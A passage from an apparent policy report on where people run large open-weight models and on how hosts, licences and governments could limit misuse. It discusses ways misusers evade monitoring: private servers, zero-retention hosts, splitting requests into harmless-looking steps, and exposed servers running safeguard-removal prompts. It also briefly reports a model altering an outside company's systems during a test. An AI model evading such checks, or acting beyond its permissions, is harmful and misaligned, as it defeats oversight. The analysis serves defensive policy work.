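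Egan and Heim propose applying the checks only above a high computing threshold, so that most customers and many small companies never encounter them. This greatly reduces the cost and the loss of privacy, but it also exempts a person renting one server. A broader rule would cover that person but burden many ordinary customers. As a middle course, a government could require a simple identity check for all large servers and closer monitoring only for very large jobs. The check would cost relatively little per customer, though it would deter misuse mainly by making people easier to trace afterwards.

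Critics also expect misusers to move elsewhere. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people to foreign providers and private hardware, where nobody can observe them. His evidence comes largely from restrictions on chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. An identity check is milder than a ban, so most lawful customers would have little reason to leave. People planning serious harm, whom the check targets, would have more reason to leave.

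Gomes suggests combining monitored clouds with subsidised access so that more users can be monitored. International agreement, which Egan and Heim included in their plan, would also help. The United States could exert pressure on its own, because American companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. American Action Forum cites Stanford University figures attributing 96% of AI computing capacity in late 2025 to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. The November rule already applies this influence to data centres abroad, and BIS could in principle make identity checks a condition of more chip exports, as it has for some sales to China.

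## Measuring where people run large open models

People can buy, rent or improvise the hardware for a large model, but that doesn't mean many do. If the size of large models leads people to use hosts, most use of the largest models should go through hosts, and people who run models themselves should mostly choose small ones. The available data fit both expectations for ordinary users, but the evidence is indirect because people who run a model privately don't report it to anyone.

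### What each kind of data covers

| Data | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on routing services | Tokens that customers send through one marketplace to many hosts | Self-hosting, and customers who buy directly from a host |
| A host's own token volumes | Everything that company serves | Other hosts and self-hosting |
| Rental companies' deployment logs | Models that customers start on rented GPUs | Machines people own, and models the company cannot identify |
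| Download counts | Requests for a model's files | Whether anyone ran the model, and copies shared elsewhere |
| Surveys and forums | The habits and reasons of people who answer or post | People who prefer not to discuss what they do |
| Internet scans | Model servers that strangers can reach | Servers that accept only local or authorised requests |

Hosts' own usage figures would be the best complement to routing data, but companies seldom publish them for individual models. Download counts are much easier to find, but they are also easier to misread. Hugging Face normally counts requests for a small file, such as the model's configuration, so someone who only looks at that file can add to the total. A company that automatically starts 50 copies of a model may add 50 downloads, while a person who gets the weights through BitTorrent adds none. Hosts also download the files, and one host may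 then serve thousands of customers. A high download count for a model as large as Kimi K3 is therefore a poor measure of how many people run it privately.

### Traffic through OpenRouter

The largest public study of hosted use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers could see each request's model, host, length and customer billing region, but not its text. To find out what people used the models for, they had software sort about 0.25% of prompts and answers into categories.

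Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Among them, small models (under 15 billion parameters) were losing share to medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more) models. The large category is too broad to test whether hardware is a barrier. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 GB at 4 bits and runs on a good desktop computer, but the category also includes Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

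DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter over the year, more than two and a half times as many as those of Qwen, the next most used open-weight developer. Before rival models caught on in mid-2025, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 alone accounted for over half of all open-weight tokens. Both have 671 billion parameters, so few customers could have run the most popular open-weight models at full speed themselves.

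The traffic has since grown about 29-fold. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, compared with 7.18 trillion in a similar week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Two versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash handled 80.4 trillion of those tokens, or 38%. The table uses OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* to compare usage by model size for one week in early December. It assumes that the updated DeepSeek model is as large as the original.

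| Model | Total parameters | Approximate memory for the weights | Tokens in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, updated version | About 750 billion | 375 GB at 4 bits | 77.8 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB as released | 4.98 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, free version | 550 billion | 275 GB at 4 bits | 4.56 trillion |
| Qwen4 35B | 35 billion | 18 GB at 4 bits | 0.5 trillion |

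Kimi K3.1 Pro handled ten times as many tokens on OpenRouter as Qwen4 35B, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. The small model had only just appeared there, so its figure may rise. More importantly, many people who want a model of that size run it at home, where OpenRouter can't count its use. Aubakirova and colleagues give the same warning about their own results, since total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell.

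Routing data omit self-hosting because every request on OpenRouter goes to a host. The figures would be the same whether one organisation or a thousand ran Kimi K3.1 Pro privately. They also exclude customers who deal directly with a developer or a large cloud company. The data are enough to establish that a great many people use very large open-weight models through hosts, but not to estimate what fraction of all users those people make up.

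Other figures confirm that hosted use of open-weight models is growing. Tunguz, an investor, put their share of OpenRouter's traffic at 69.1% in mid-2026, counting only tokens from models he could classify as open or closed. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that the share reached 56% in August on a similar service run by Vercel, a cloud company for web developers. Some of this growth probably comes from customers who used to buy closed models. A host, rather than the developer, now supervises their use, which could mean weaker oversight.

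Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay, a category that includes games, fiction and adult content, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens. They think one attraction is that open-weight models often have fewer content filters. Roleplay is mostly harmless, but its popularity gives some reason for concern, since it suggests that many customers of the companies that host these models chose them partly because they refuse fewer requests.

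### What people run on their own servers

The best evidence on self-hosting comes from scans for copies of Ollama that are open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for such machines with Censys, a company that maps the internet. *Silent Brothers*, the SentinelLABS report, puts the total at 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days. The scans found 36% of them just once, while the 13% found more than 100 times accounted for about three-quarters of all observations.

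The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the machines, and models of 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion were nearly as common. These groups overlap because many machines held several models. Of all the copies the team recorded, quantized or not, 72% used 4 bits per weight. At that precision, the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model take up about 7 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. SentinelLABS attributes the pattern to the limits of common hardware.

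The scan is good evidence about casual self-hosting but weak evidence about very large models. People mainly use Ollama on single computers, while someone running Kimi K3 on 8 or 16 server GPUs would more likely use vLLM or SGLang, which the scan did not cover. The scan also missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, as a person with something to hide has good reason to do.

The exposed machines also give misusers an option outside the five conditions. A stranger can send requests to one of them without an account or payment, and the owner pays for the electricity. At least 201 of the machines used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. Most of the models are small, so they are of little use to someone who needs the abilities of Kimi K3, but much more useful for spam and simple fraud.

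Institutions that care about privacy seem to respond to hardware limits as hobbyists do. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026) describes services at Dutch universities. VU Amsterdam built Nebula to avoid sending sensitive research data to outside companies. It has two GPUs and has handled up to about 35 users at once. TU Delft's service runs on three Nvidia L40S GPUs with 48 GB each, or 144 GB in total. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 404 GB even in its usual 4-bit version, so neither university could run it at full speed on this equipment, and both accepted smaller models to preserve privacy.

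The claim that size limits misuse assumes that people who can't run a large model will go to a host. Some will instead run a smaller model privately, which weakens supervision by hosts but also leaves these people without the larger model's abilities.

Rental companies can see a different group of self-hosters. RunPod analysed logs from a service used by more than 500,000 developers and found that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as its customers' most deployed family of models, according to a daily.dev summary. Hardly anyone deployed Llama 4, whose released versions have at least 109 billion parameters. Size may be part of the reason, but the summary cites cost, speed and ease of fine-tuning, and Qwen's range includes both small and large models. The logs are therefore only weak evidence that renters avoid large models.

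*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) used discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, to study why they do so. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments. Members valued privacy, reliability, control over the model, the chance to experiment and freedom from what they saw as censorship. The difficulty of learning the software and the better performance of closed models put people off.

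The forum study can't show how many members run large models. It excluded posts about particular consumer hardware, and a forum attracts enthusiasts, who tolerate more inconvenience than most people. The data also end ten days after DeepSeek-R1's release, before very large open-weight models became common.

Developers building products face similar obstacles. The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 of them in May 2026 (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that 79% of developers adding AI features used open models, but many struggled with them. About 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge, 24% named maintenance, and 23% named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling. SlashData notes that a hosted service takes over much of this work.

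The 79% covers models of every size and may include developers who use open models through a host without downloading them, so it does not measure the rate of self-hosting.

### Kimi K3 since its release

Seven hosts were selling Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on 27 July 2026, the day its weights were released. Willison noted that most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot had given some companies the files early, according to Baseten's *How to build a day zero API for Kimi K3*. Fireworks offered to train the model for customers as well as run it. DeepInfra (2026) added it on 10 August.

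By 5 October, 21 companies were selling access to Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison on the website ModelIndex.ai, lists 26 offers because some companies sell several versions. The sellers include Amazon, Alibaba, DigitalOcean and much smaller firms. Eight of them, including Moonshot, charged $3 for input and $15 for output for their standard service. The rest charged from $0.65 to $3.45 for input and from $9 to $17.25 for output. Some faster or regional versions cost more.

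These hosts are also much faster than a cheap private machine. Of the hosts the site had timed, all but one generated 33 to 235 tokens per second, while four linked Mac Studios, which cost about $78,000, would probably generate about 10.

The number of hosts may already be falling. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis marked Kimi K3 as out of date and recommended Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it still had results for nine providers, according to DeepInfra. That figure counts only the providers it tested, so it can't be compared directly with October's 21. By 27 November 2026, the listing *Kimi K2 0905 API Pricing & Speed* showed only one company, Novita, still offering the older Kimi K2 0905, a trillion-parameter model from September 2025. When the last host drops a model, anyone who wants that exact version has to run it themselves.

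Much less is known about organisations that run Kimi K3 on their own servers. vLLM published working instructions for running the model on the day it was released, and at least one person got it running on 16 H200 GPUs. But nobody appears to have published a count of these organisations, and a company with its own servers has little reason to announce what it runs on them.

LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* argues that running the model privately makes sense mainly for organisations that already operate groups of GPU servers. Other customers can use a host and fall back on the public weights if the service disappears. LLM Gateway sells access to hosted models, so it has an interest in that advice, but the costs support it.

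### When self-hosting becomes cheaper

A server costs the same whether it handles one conversation or fifty. At the $96 an hour given in the previous section, a single user receiving 100 tokens per second pays about $267 per million tokens. If 50 people share the server and each receives 40 tokens per second, the cost falls to about $13 per million, slightly less than Moonshot's price for output. Few single organisations can keep their servers as busy as hosts can, because hosts can combine the requests of thousands of customers.

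The volume at which self-hosting becomes cheaper is:

break-even requests per day = daily cost of the server ÷ host's charge per request

Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request on OpenRouter had grown to about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. At Moonshot's prices, such a request costs 2.4 cents, with 1.8 cents for input and 0.6 cents for output. Relace charges the least for such a request of any company on the October list, at about 0.9 cents.

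Renting an eight-GPU B300 server costs $2,304 a day. Buying one for $550,000 and using it for three years comes to about $500 a day. Electricity adds about $54 a day (15 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour), and maintenance adds about $137 a day if it takes $50,000 of an engineer's time each year. Under these assumptions, owning the server costs about $700 a day.

| Server for Kimi K3 | Cost per day | Break-even at Moonshot's price | Break-even at the cheapest price |
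|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | $2,304 | 96,000 requests (614 million tokens) | 253,000 requests (1.6 billion tokens) |
| Bought and used for three years | About $700 | 29,000 requests (187 million tokens) | 77,000 requests (492 million tokens) |

At Moonshot's price, a company whose employees each made 50 requests a day would need about 1,900 employees to justify renting a server, or about 580 to justify buying one. The figure of 50 is invented, and software agents can make far more requests than a person. One server could probably handle the load, since at 2,000 output tokens per second it could answer about 430,000 such requests a day if it also kept up with the input.

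Cached input raises the break-even volume. Many requests repeat text the host has already processed, such as earlier parts of a conversation, and Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for that text. If 80% of the input were cached, the average request would cost 1.1 cents and every break-even volume at Moonshot's price would more than double.

A company can also move only part of its work to its own machines. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a start-up that wanted to spend less on commercial AI. The paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the work the start-up sent to commercial services was routine coordination, and that models on its own machines could do about 90% of that. The start-up could therefore move roughly a third of its use in-house and leave the harder work with outside services. It still had to pay for equipment, electricity and engineers' time.

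### Why misusers may choose differently

Ordinary customers save money by using a host, but misusers may care more about secrecy. Renting a private server for the 500-step intrusion in the previous section would cost $300 to $600. If the agent reads 6,000 tokens and writes 2,000 at each step, Moonshot would charge about $24 for the same job, so secrecy would add only a few hundred dollars.

Some people, such as the members of r/LocalLLaMA, already accept extra cost and difficulty for privacy and fewer refusals. Lee and colleagues did not study criminals, and most members' reasons are surely innocent. But someone who wants to misuse a model has even stronger reasons to want privacy and fewer refusals.

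Traffic data could not reveal such a choice, even if a thousand misusers left for private servers. If each of them ran that 500-step job in the same week, they would use 4 billion tokens in total. That is less than 0.1% of the traffic that Kimi K3.1 Pro handled on OpenRouter in one week of early December, and about one-eightieth of its growth since the week before.

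## Judging hosts' rules and the means of changing them

Steering people towards hosts limits misuse only if the hosts forbid misuse, detect it and act on it. A lax host can also become strict later.

### Rules at six hosts and a routing service

Customers can get Moonshot's Kimi models from Moonshot itself, from specialist American hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks, from the data company Databricks, and through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies. DeepSeek sells access to its own models, and Google offers open-weight models on its cloud service, Vertex AI.

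Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), which covers its consumer service, has the longest list of forbidden uses. It prohibits hacking, fraud and promoting terrorism, but also gossip, vulgarity and opposing the basic principles of China's constitution. Users may not try to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions, or use garbled text and homophones to evade the company's detection. Much of the list has little to do with the misuse that worries foreign governments, so a list's length is a poor measure of the protection it gives.

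In the terms for its developer platform, DeepSeek (2025) describes the service as "neutral" technology and makes anyone who builds an application on it responsible for supervising that application's users. Together AI bans obscene material, malware and anything that encourages a crime. It also tells customers to follow each model's own terms, which override Together AI's if they conflict.

Databricks adds only two prohibitions for Kimi models, and both protect Moonshot's business. Customers may not remove Moonshot's notices or use the models to build competing ones. Their general contract with Databricks still applies.

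For Fireworks and OpenRouter, the table relies partly on ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service* and *OpenRouter Terms of Service*, two pages on a website that tracks changes to companies' contracts. Software writes at least some of the site's summaries without a person checking them, so an assessor should read the contracts themselves before making a decision that depends on their terms.

| Service | Forbidden uses include | What a new customer provides | When the company can suspend access |
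|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi | Hacking, fraud, promoting terrorism, pornography, some political content | A mobile number, or an account elsewhere with a verified real name | After any violation, without notice |
| DeepSeek's developer platform | Breaking the law, infringing other people's rights | An account, and usually prepayment | After any violation, without notice |
| Together AI | Crime, obscenity, harm to minors, malware | Contact and billing details | After a breach, to prevent a credible risk of harm, or when the law requires it |
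| Fireworks | Anything beyond personal or internal business use | An account for a person or a company | With or without a reason or notice |
| Databricks, Kimi models | Building competing models, removing notices, breaches of the general contract | A customer contract | Immediately, on reasonable suspicion of a breach |
| OpenRouter | Use by anyone under 18, uploading files without the right to do so | An account and at least $5 of credit | When it reasonably believes this will protect the service, a user or someone else |

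Every company in the table has the contractual power to cut off a dangerous customer, so weak powers are not the main problem. Together AI's right to act on a "credible risk of harm" is especially useful, because someone can ask dangerous questions about a pathogen without clearly committing a crime. But the right to suspend customers doesn't oblige a company to look for misuse, and none of these contracts commits the company to a particular level of monitoring.

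Most of the identity requirements are light. Many services require only an email address and a working payment card, and a criminal may have a stolen card. Together AI stores confirmation that a payment went through but not the card details, so an investigator would have to trace the payment through another company. Moonshot's requirement should make Chinese users easier to trace, since mobile numbers in China are tied to verified identities. A business contract like Databricks' probably deters casual misusers because negotiating or signing one takes effort, though a front company could still sign one.

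Developers' policies vary as much as hosts' do. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 distinct restrictions across 30 developers. Only three of the ten developers in Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) disclosed how they enforced their policies. Both findings are two years old, but enforcement is still the hardest part of a policy for an outsider to check.

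### What a host can detect

A host's computers process every request, but its staff may not read any of them. Detection normally starts with a classifier, a program that scores a prompt or an answer for signs of a forbidden use. The host can then block the answer, send the exchange to a human reviewer, or count it against the customer's account.

The volume of traffic makes human review difficult. Customers sent Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly 780 million requests through OpenRouter in one week of early December, going by the average request length in the previous section. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand would produce about 780,000 false alarms. If each reviewer checked 200 a day, five days a week, the hosts would need about 780 reviewers for one model. They are therefore likely to set their classifiers to catch only the clearest cases, or to let software handle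 the flagged requests.

Open-weight models also come without the filters that closed-model companies run on their own servers. According to *Vendors adding Fireworks* (2026), a blog post by PromptArmor, which monitors business software for AI risks, leading American developers restrict security and biology work through their programming interfaces, while open-weight models carry no such restrictions. A host has to build or buy these filters, and each one costs money, slows the service slightly and annoys some legitimate customers.

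Some hosts screen for particular material. OpenRouter began offering file storage in September 2026 and automatically checks uploads for malware and child sexual abuse material, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Google runs safety classifiers on prompts. Together AI reserves the right to monitor customers' use, but that does not establish how much it monitors.

Routing services and applications make misusers harder to identify. If someone reaches Kimi K3 through an app, the host sees the app developer's account and may not know which of the app's users sent a request. The developer knows the user but may never read the text. The host also has a reason to hesitate before suspending the developer's account, because doing so cuts off every user of the app. DeepSeek's terms deal with this by requiring the developer to monitor its users, but a small developer may lack the staff and software to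 do it.

Because the weights are public, an assessor can measure a host's filtering by sending the same prohibited requests to the host and to an unfiltered copy of the model on a rented server. If the unfiltered copy answers and the host does not, the host has probably added a filter. If both refuse, the refusal comes from the model, and an altered copy would not have it. The assessor needs the host's permission, since Together AI, for one, prohibits unauthorised testing of its security. The host should also explain what happens after it blocks a request, because a block barely hinders a misuser who can keep rephrasing the request.

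### How promises not to keep data limit investigation

Many hosts offer zero data retention, meaning they delete prompts and answers as soon as they have processed them. Law firms, hospitals and software companies want this for good reasons. Together AI customers can turn it on in their account settings, and the company then cannot retrieve the text, even for the customer.

OpenRouter sorts hosts' policies into tiers, including zero retention and "safety retention". It says that under safety retention, Google deletes prompts by default but may keep a prompt for up to 90 days if its classifiers flag it. Safety retention also applies to open-weight models on Vertex AI.

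OpenRouter itself normally records the time of each request, the model used and the number of tokens, but not the text, according to Harshika, a blogger for the software company Char. It gives customers a 1% discount if they let it log their prompts. OpenRouter says customers can't delete their activity logs. Investigators may therefore be able to find out which models an account used and when.

| Service | What it keeps | What that could tell an investigator |
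|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi | Registration data, behaviour records and other logs, even after a user closes an account | Who the user was and at least some of what they did |
| DeepSeek's developer platform | Records of behaviour it suspects is illegal, which it reports to the authorities | Details of cases DeepSeek noticed |
| Together AI with zero retention | Account details and technical usage data | Who the customer was, but not what they asked |
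| Vertex AI with safety retention | Prompts that classifiers flag | The text of flagged requests only |
| OpenRouter by default | Times, models and token counts | How much an account used each model, and when |

Suppose police find a weapon recipe on a suspect's computer a month after the suspect wrote it with a hosted model. If the host kept everything, the police could read the whole conversation and search other accounts for similar ones. With safety retention, they could read only what a classifier flagged at the time. With zero retention, they would have only the account and billing records.

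Zero retention also makes misuse harder to detect while it is happening. Someone can split a dangerous project into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while safety systems compatible with zero retention have judged each interaction alone.

Anthropic dealt with this problem by requiring business customers to accept 30 days' data retention for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI is testing an alternative in which software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. The text stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI, encrypted with keys the customer controls. A company that hosts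 open-weight models could adopt either method, but if it required retention, it could lose customers to rivals selling the same model without that requirement.

OpenRouter customers can change one setting to send requests only to zero-retention hosts. If a host's policy is unclear, OpenRouter assumes that the host stores prompts and trains on them. OpenRouter also sometimes negotiates stricter privacy terms than a host's usual ones. These protections are sensible for honest customers, but they also let a misuser avoid every host that keeps evidence.

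### How quickly a host can change its own rules

A host can tighten its rules without anyone else's agreement. OpenRouter raised its minimum age from 13 to 18 on 1 September 2026 and removed the option of parental consent. Fireworks can change its terms at any time, provided it notifies customers of important changes. A host can add filters even faster, since it can block requests it already prohibits without changing the contract.

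A host can quickly restrict access to an open model. In early November 2025, Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website for trying out models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained days earlier that Gemma had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, however, and anyone could still download it.

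There is no comparably clear public case of an independent host withdrawing a model as large as Kimi K3 because customers misused it. Hosts have dropped older models such as Kimi K2 0905, but apparently for commercial reasons. Hugging Face removed an altered GLM-5.3, but this affected downloads rather than a hosted service. Hosts may ban individual customers quietly, so the lack of public cases does not show that they ignore misuse, but it leaves an assessor with little evidence of whether a host would give up the revenue from a popular model.

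Closed-model developers can impose stricter rules on the companies that build on their models and, through them, on those companies' customers. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic added terms that allowed people to review, for safety, how its models with advanced hacking abilities were used. The terms overrode earlier promises of zero data retention. PromptArmor found that Glean, which builds workplace software on other companies' models, published a matching addendum for its own customers two days later. Glean had to accept the terms to use the models. For an open-weight model, the nearest equivalent is the developer's licence.

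### What the Kimi and Llama licences require

The Kimi K3 License lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It lists no forbidden uses and requires only that people obey the law. Its strictest condition applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which let customers run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence has the same requirement.

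The threshold applies to the whole group's revenue, so a large cloud company needs an agreement even if it earns almost nothing from Kimi. The condition also covers derivative works, including versions altered to remove refusals. But Moonshot exempted internal use, services that only relay requests to another host, and products that use the model only within particular features. OpenRouter therefore appears to need no agreement for Kimi K3, although the large hosts it relays requests to do need one.

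Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to prohibit weapons work and hacking, verify customers who want high volumes, filter requests, keep flagged prompts for 90 days and report serious incidents. It could also reserve the right to end the agreement with any host that didn't comply. Because the agreements are contracts with known companies, Moonshot could renegotiate them even after the weights were public, whereas it can't change the licence on copies that people already have.

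Databricks' terms suggest that hosts can pass on a developer's conditions. Databricks bans customers from using Kimi to build competing models, probably because Moonshot asked it to. For OpenAI's models, it publishes a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which prohibits help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among many other things. Databricks therefore already has a way to give customers a developer's safety rules, but nothing in its Kimi terms indicates that Moonshot has asked it to do so.

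Moonshot has little commercial reason to ask hosts to take on strict safety duties. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that the company needs other hosts to meet demand and probably wants a share of their revenue. Strict duties would raise hosts' costs and might lead some to offer a rival model instead. Hosts can also keep selling older Kimi models because, as Willison explains, the K2 licence only required large businesses to display the model's name.

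The $20 million threshold creates a more serious gap. A small company that sells an uncensored version of Kimi to a few thousand subscribers needs no agreement. At $20 a month, the price Abliteration charges for its altered GLM-5.3, a host could have about 83,000 subscribers before reaching the threshold. Moonshot could lower the threshold for future models, or exempt small hosts only if they ran the model with its safeguards intact.

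Meta took the opposite approach with Llama. The Llama 3.1 licence includes a use policy that applies to hosts of every size and prohibits weapons development, malware, fraud and military uses, among other things.

| | Kimi K3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Whatever the law forbids | A detailed list, including some lawful activities |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Companies whose products had over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model |
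| What applies to a small host | The general conditions | The full use policy |
| What happens after a breach | The licence sets out no procedure | Meta can end the licence and require the user to delete the model |

Llama's licence gives Meta a clear right to act against a host that tolerates prohibited uses. It does much less against private users, whom Meta can't see. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite the ban on military use, and concludes that technical access to weights matters more than legal restrictions. That is persuasive for someone with a private copy, but less so for a commercial host, which can be identified and has customers to lose. An ideal licence for limiting misuse would combine Llama's use policy with Moonshot's separate agreements.

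### Pressure from suppliers and other hosts

Many hosts rent their servers from larger cloud companies and take card payments through other firms. Any of these suppliers can threaten to stop serving a host, even if no law requires it.

In May 2025, Civitai, a site that hosts and runs open image models, banned models made to imitate real people, partly because of pressure from payment companies. Its card processor still cut it off that month because of explicit content. Such pressure is likely to work best against material that embarrasses a payment company. A processor can recognise a site that advertises pornography, but it can't tell whether a general-purpose host's customers are writing malware.

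A host that loses its cloud supplier can look for another. When Amazon stopped serving the social network Parler in January 2021, the site was offline for about five weeks before a smaller company took it on. Finding hundreds of suitable GPUs would be harder than finding ordinary web servers, especially during a shortage, but a service with few customers could run on one or two machines.

An industry agreement could reduce the advantage that lax hosts have over strict ones. Hosts could adopt a common minimum for identity checks and retention, or warn one another about abusive accounts, as online platforms already do with known images of child abuse. A standard would be easier to adopt if the largest cloud companies required it of the hosts that rent from them. So far, companies have organised more visibly against government restrictions. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more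 than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad limits on open models. The letter doesn't commit its signatories to common rules for hosts, though a company can reasonably support such rules while opposing a ban.

### Using export controls and sanctions

Governments can regulate companies that run open-weight models, even though they can't recall weights that have been downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Hosts and data centres are the obvious points because they have staff, property and bank accounts within a government's jurisdiction.

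Moonshot's licence makes this easier for the United States. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information, which the government could not easily prohibit. A paid agreement with Moonshot, however, is clearly a business transaction. Interconnected points out that the government could block such agreements under rules on technology transactions with foreign adversaries, or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

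If either step stopped American hosts from dealing with Moonshot, the company could not use its agreements with them to impose safety duties. Kimi's customers would have to use foreign hosts, run the weights themselves or choose another model. The first two options would put them further from American oversight.

Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was also considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Cautious hosts would probably drop those models under such an order. But the order would apply only to models from China, so a host could still offer an equally dangerous American model with no filters. Liability under a rule aimed at misuse would instead depend on whether the host had taken reasonable precautions, whoever made the model.

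China could impose controls of its own. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing appeared to be considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. These could stop Moonshot from releasing its next model but would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 already on foreign servers.

### Including open-weight models in risk reviews

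The American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that it should include them, because publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less dangerous. His example is Meta, which planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after an earlier closed version had altered an outside company's systems during a test. He would also ban models that failed the review.

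Critics reply that misusers would download the model anyway and remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that governments ban many things that criminals can still obtain. He adds that people need a download site to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that an American ban can apply to both.

MacCarthy's first answer is weak, because the developer of an open model can't withdraw a tampered version as the developer of a closed model can. His answer about cloud companies is stronger for a very large model than for a small one. A ban would remove Kimi K3 from American hosts and make large-scale use much harder, but it would not stop someone with a copy from a BitTorrent archive and a $25,000 server. He accepts that foreign hosts and data centres are the main difficulty. He proposes cooperation with China, and suggests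 requiring any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules.

Some people who oppose a ban support testing. Dario Amodei wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Testing could also help hosts, because if a review found that a model gave useful help with biological weapons, the government could require biology filters only for that model, at every host that offered it.

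### What the EU AI Act asks of hosts

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the developer that places a model on the European market. A host that serves someone else's unaltered model generally has no duty under those provisions to identify customers, filter prompts or keep records. Hosts have other obligations, such as those under data protection law, but these often lead them to keep less data.

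Developers have further duties if their models pose systemic risk. By the common estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token, Kimi K3 would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion training tokens. Its developer, Moonshot, would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Moonshot can't easily learn of incidents at other companies' services unless those companies report them, so it would have a legal reason to include incident reporting in its agreements with hosts.

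The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues explain that it recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to companies that use the model. This focus makes sense for copies on private machines, but a host can monitor its own service. European lawmakers could close much of the gap by giving hosts of systemic-risk models their own duties.

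### The June 2026 directive

Hosted access can end abruptly, as it did at Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. *Open or Closed*, an event page from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, calls the licence requirement the first case of a government treating a frontier model itself as a controlled item. The government later removed the controls, and access returned on 1 July.

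The speed was possible because Anthropic controlled every copy its customers could use. A similar order about Kimi K3 could stop American hosts just as quickly, but hosts in other countries might ignore it, and copies on people's own servers would keep running.

The order also shows that identity checks are useful for more than catching criminals. Anthropic had to shut out Americans because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. Most hosts of open-weight models collect no more than an email address and payment details, so a narrow legal restriction on who may use a model would also force them to choose between shutting it down entirely and breaking the law. A host that had verified its customers' identities could cut off only the people the restriction covered.

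Governments can misuse this power too. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that the United States has no coherent legal standard for when to use it. Sudden shutdowns give legitimate businesses a strong reason to prefer open weights and private servers, which no order can switch off. Officials who rely on hosts to monitor for misuse should want clear rules for emergency orders, because arbitrary orders may drive away the hosts' most careful customers.

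### Whether misusers simply change hosts

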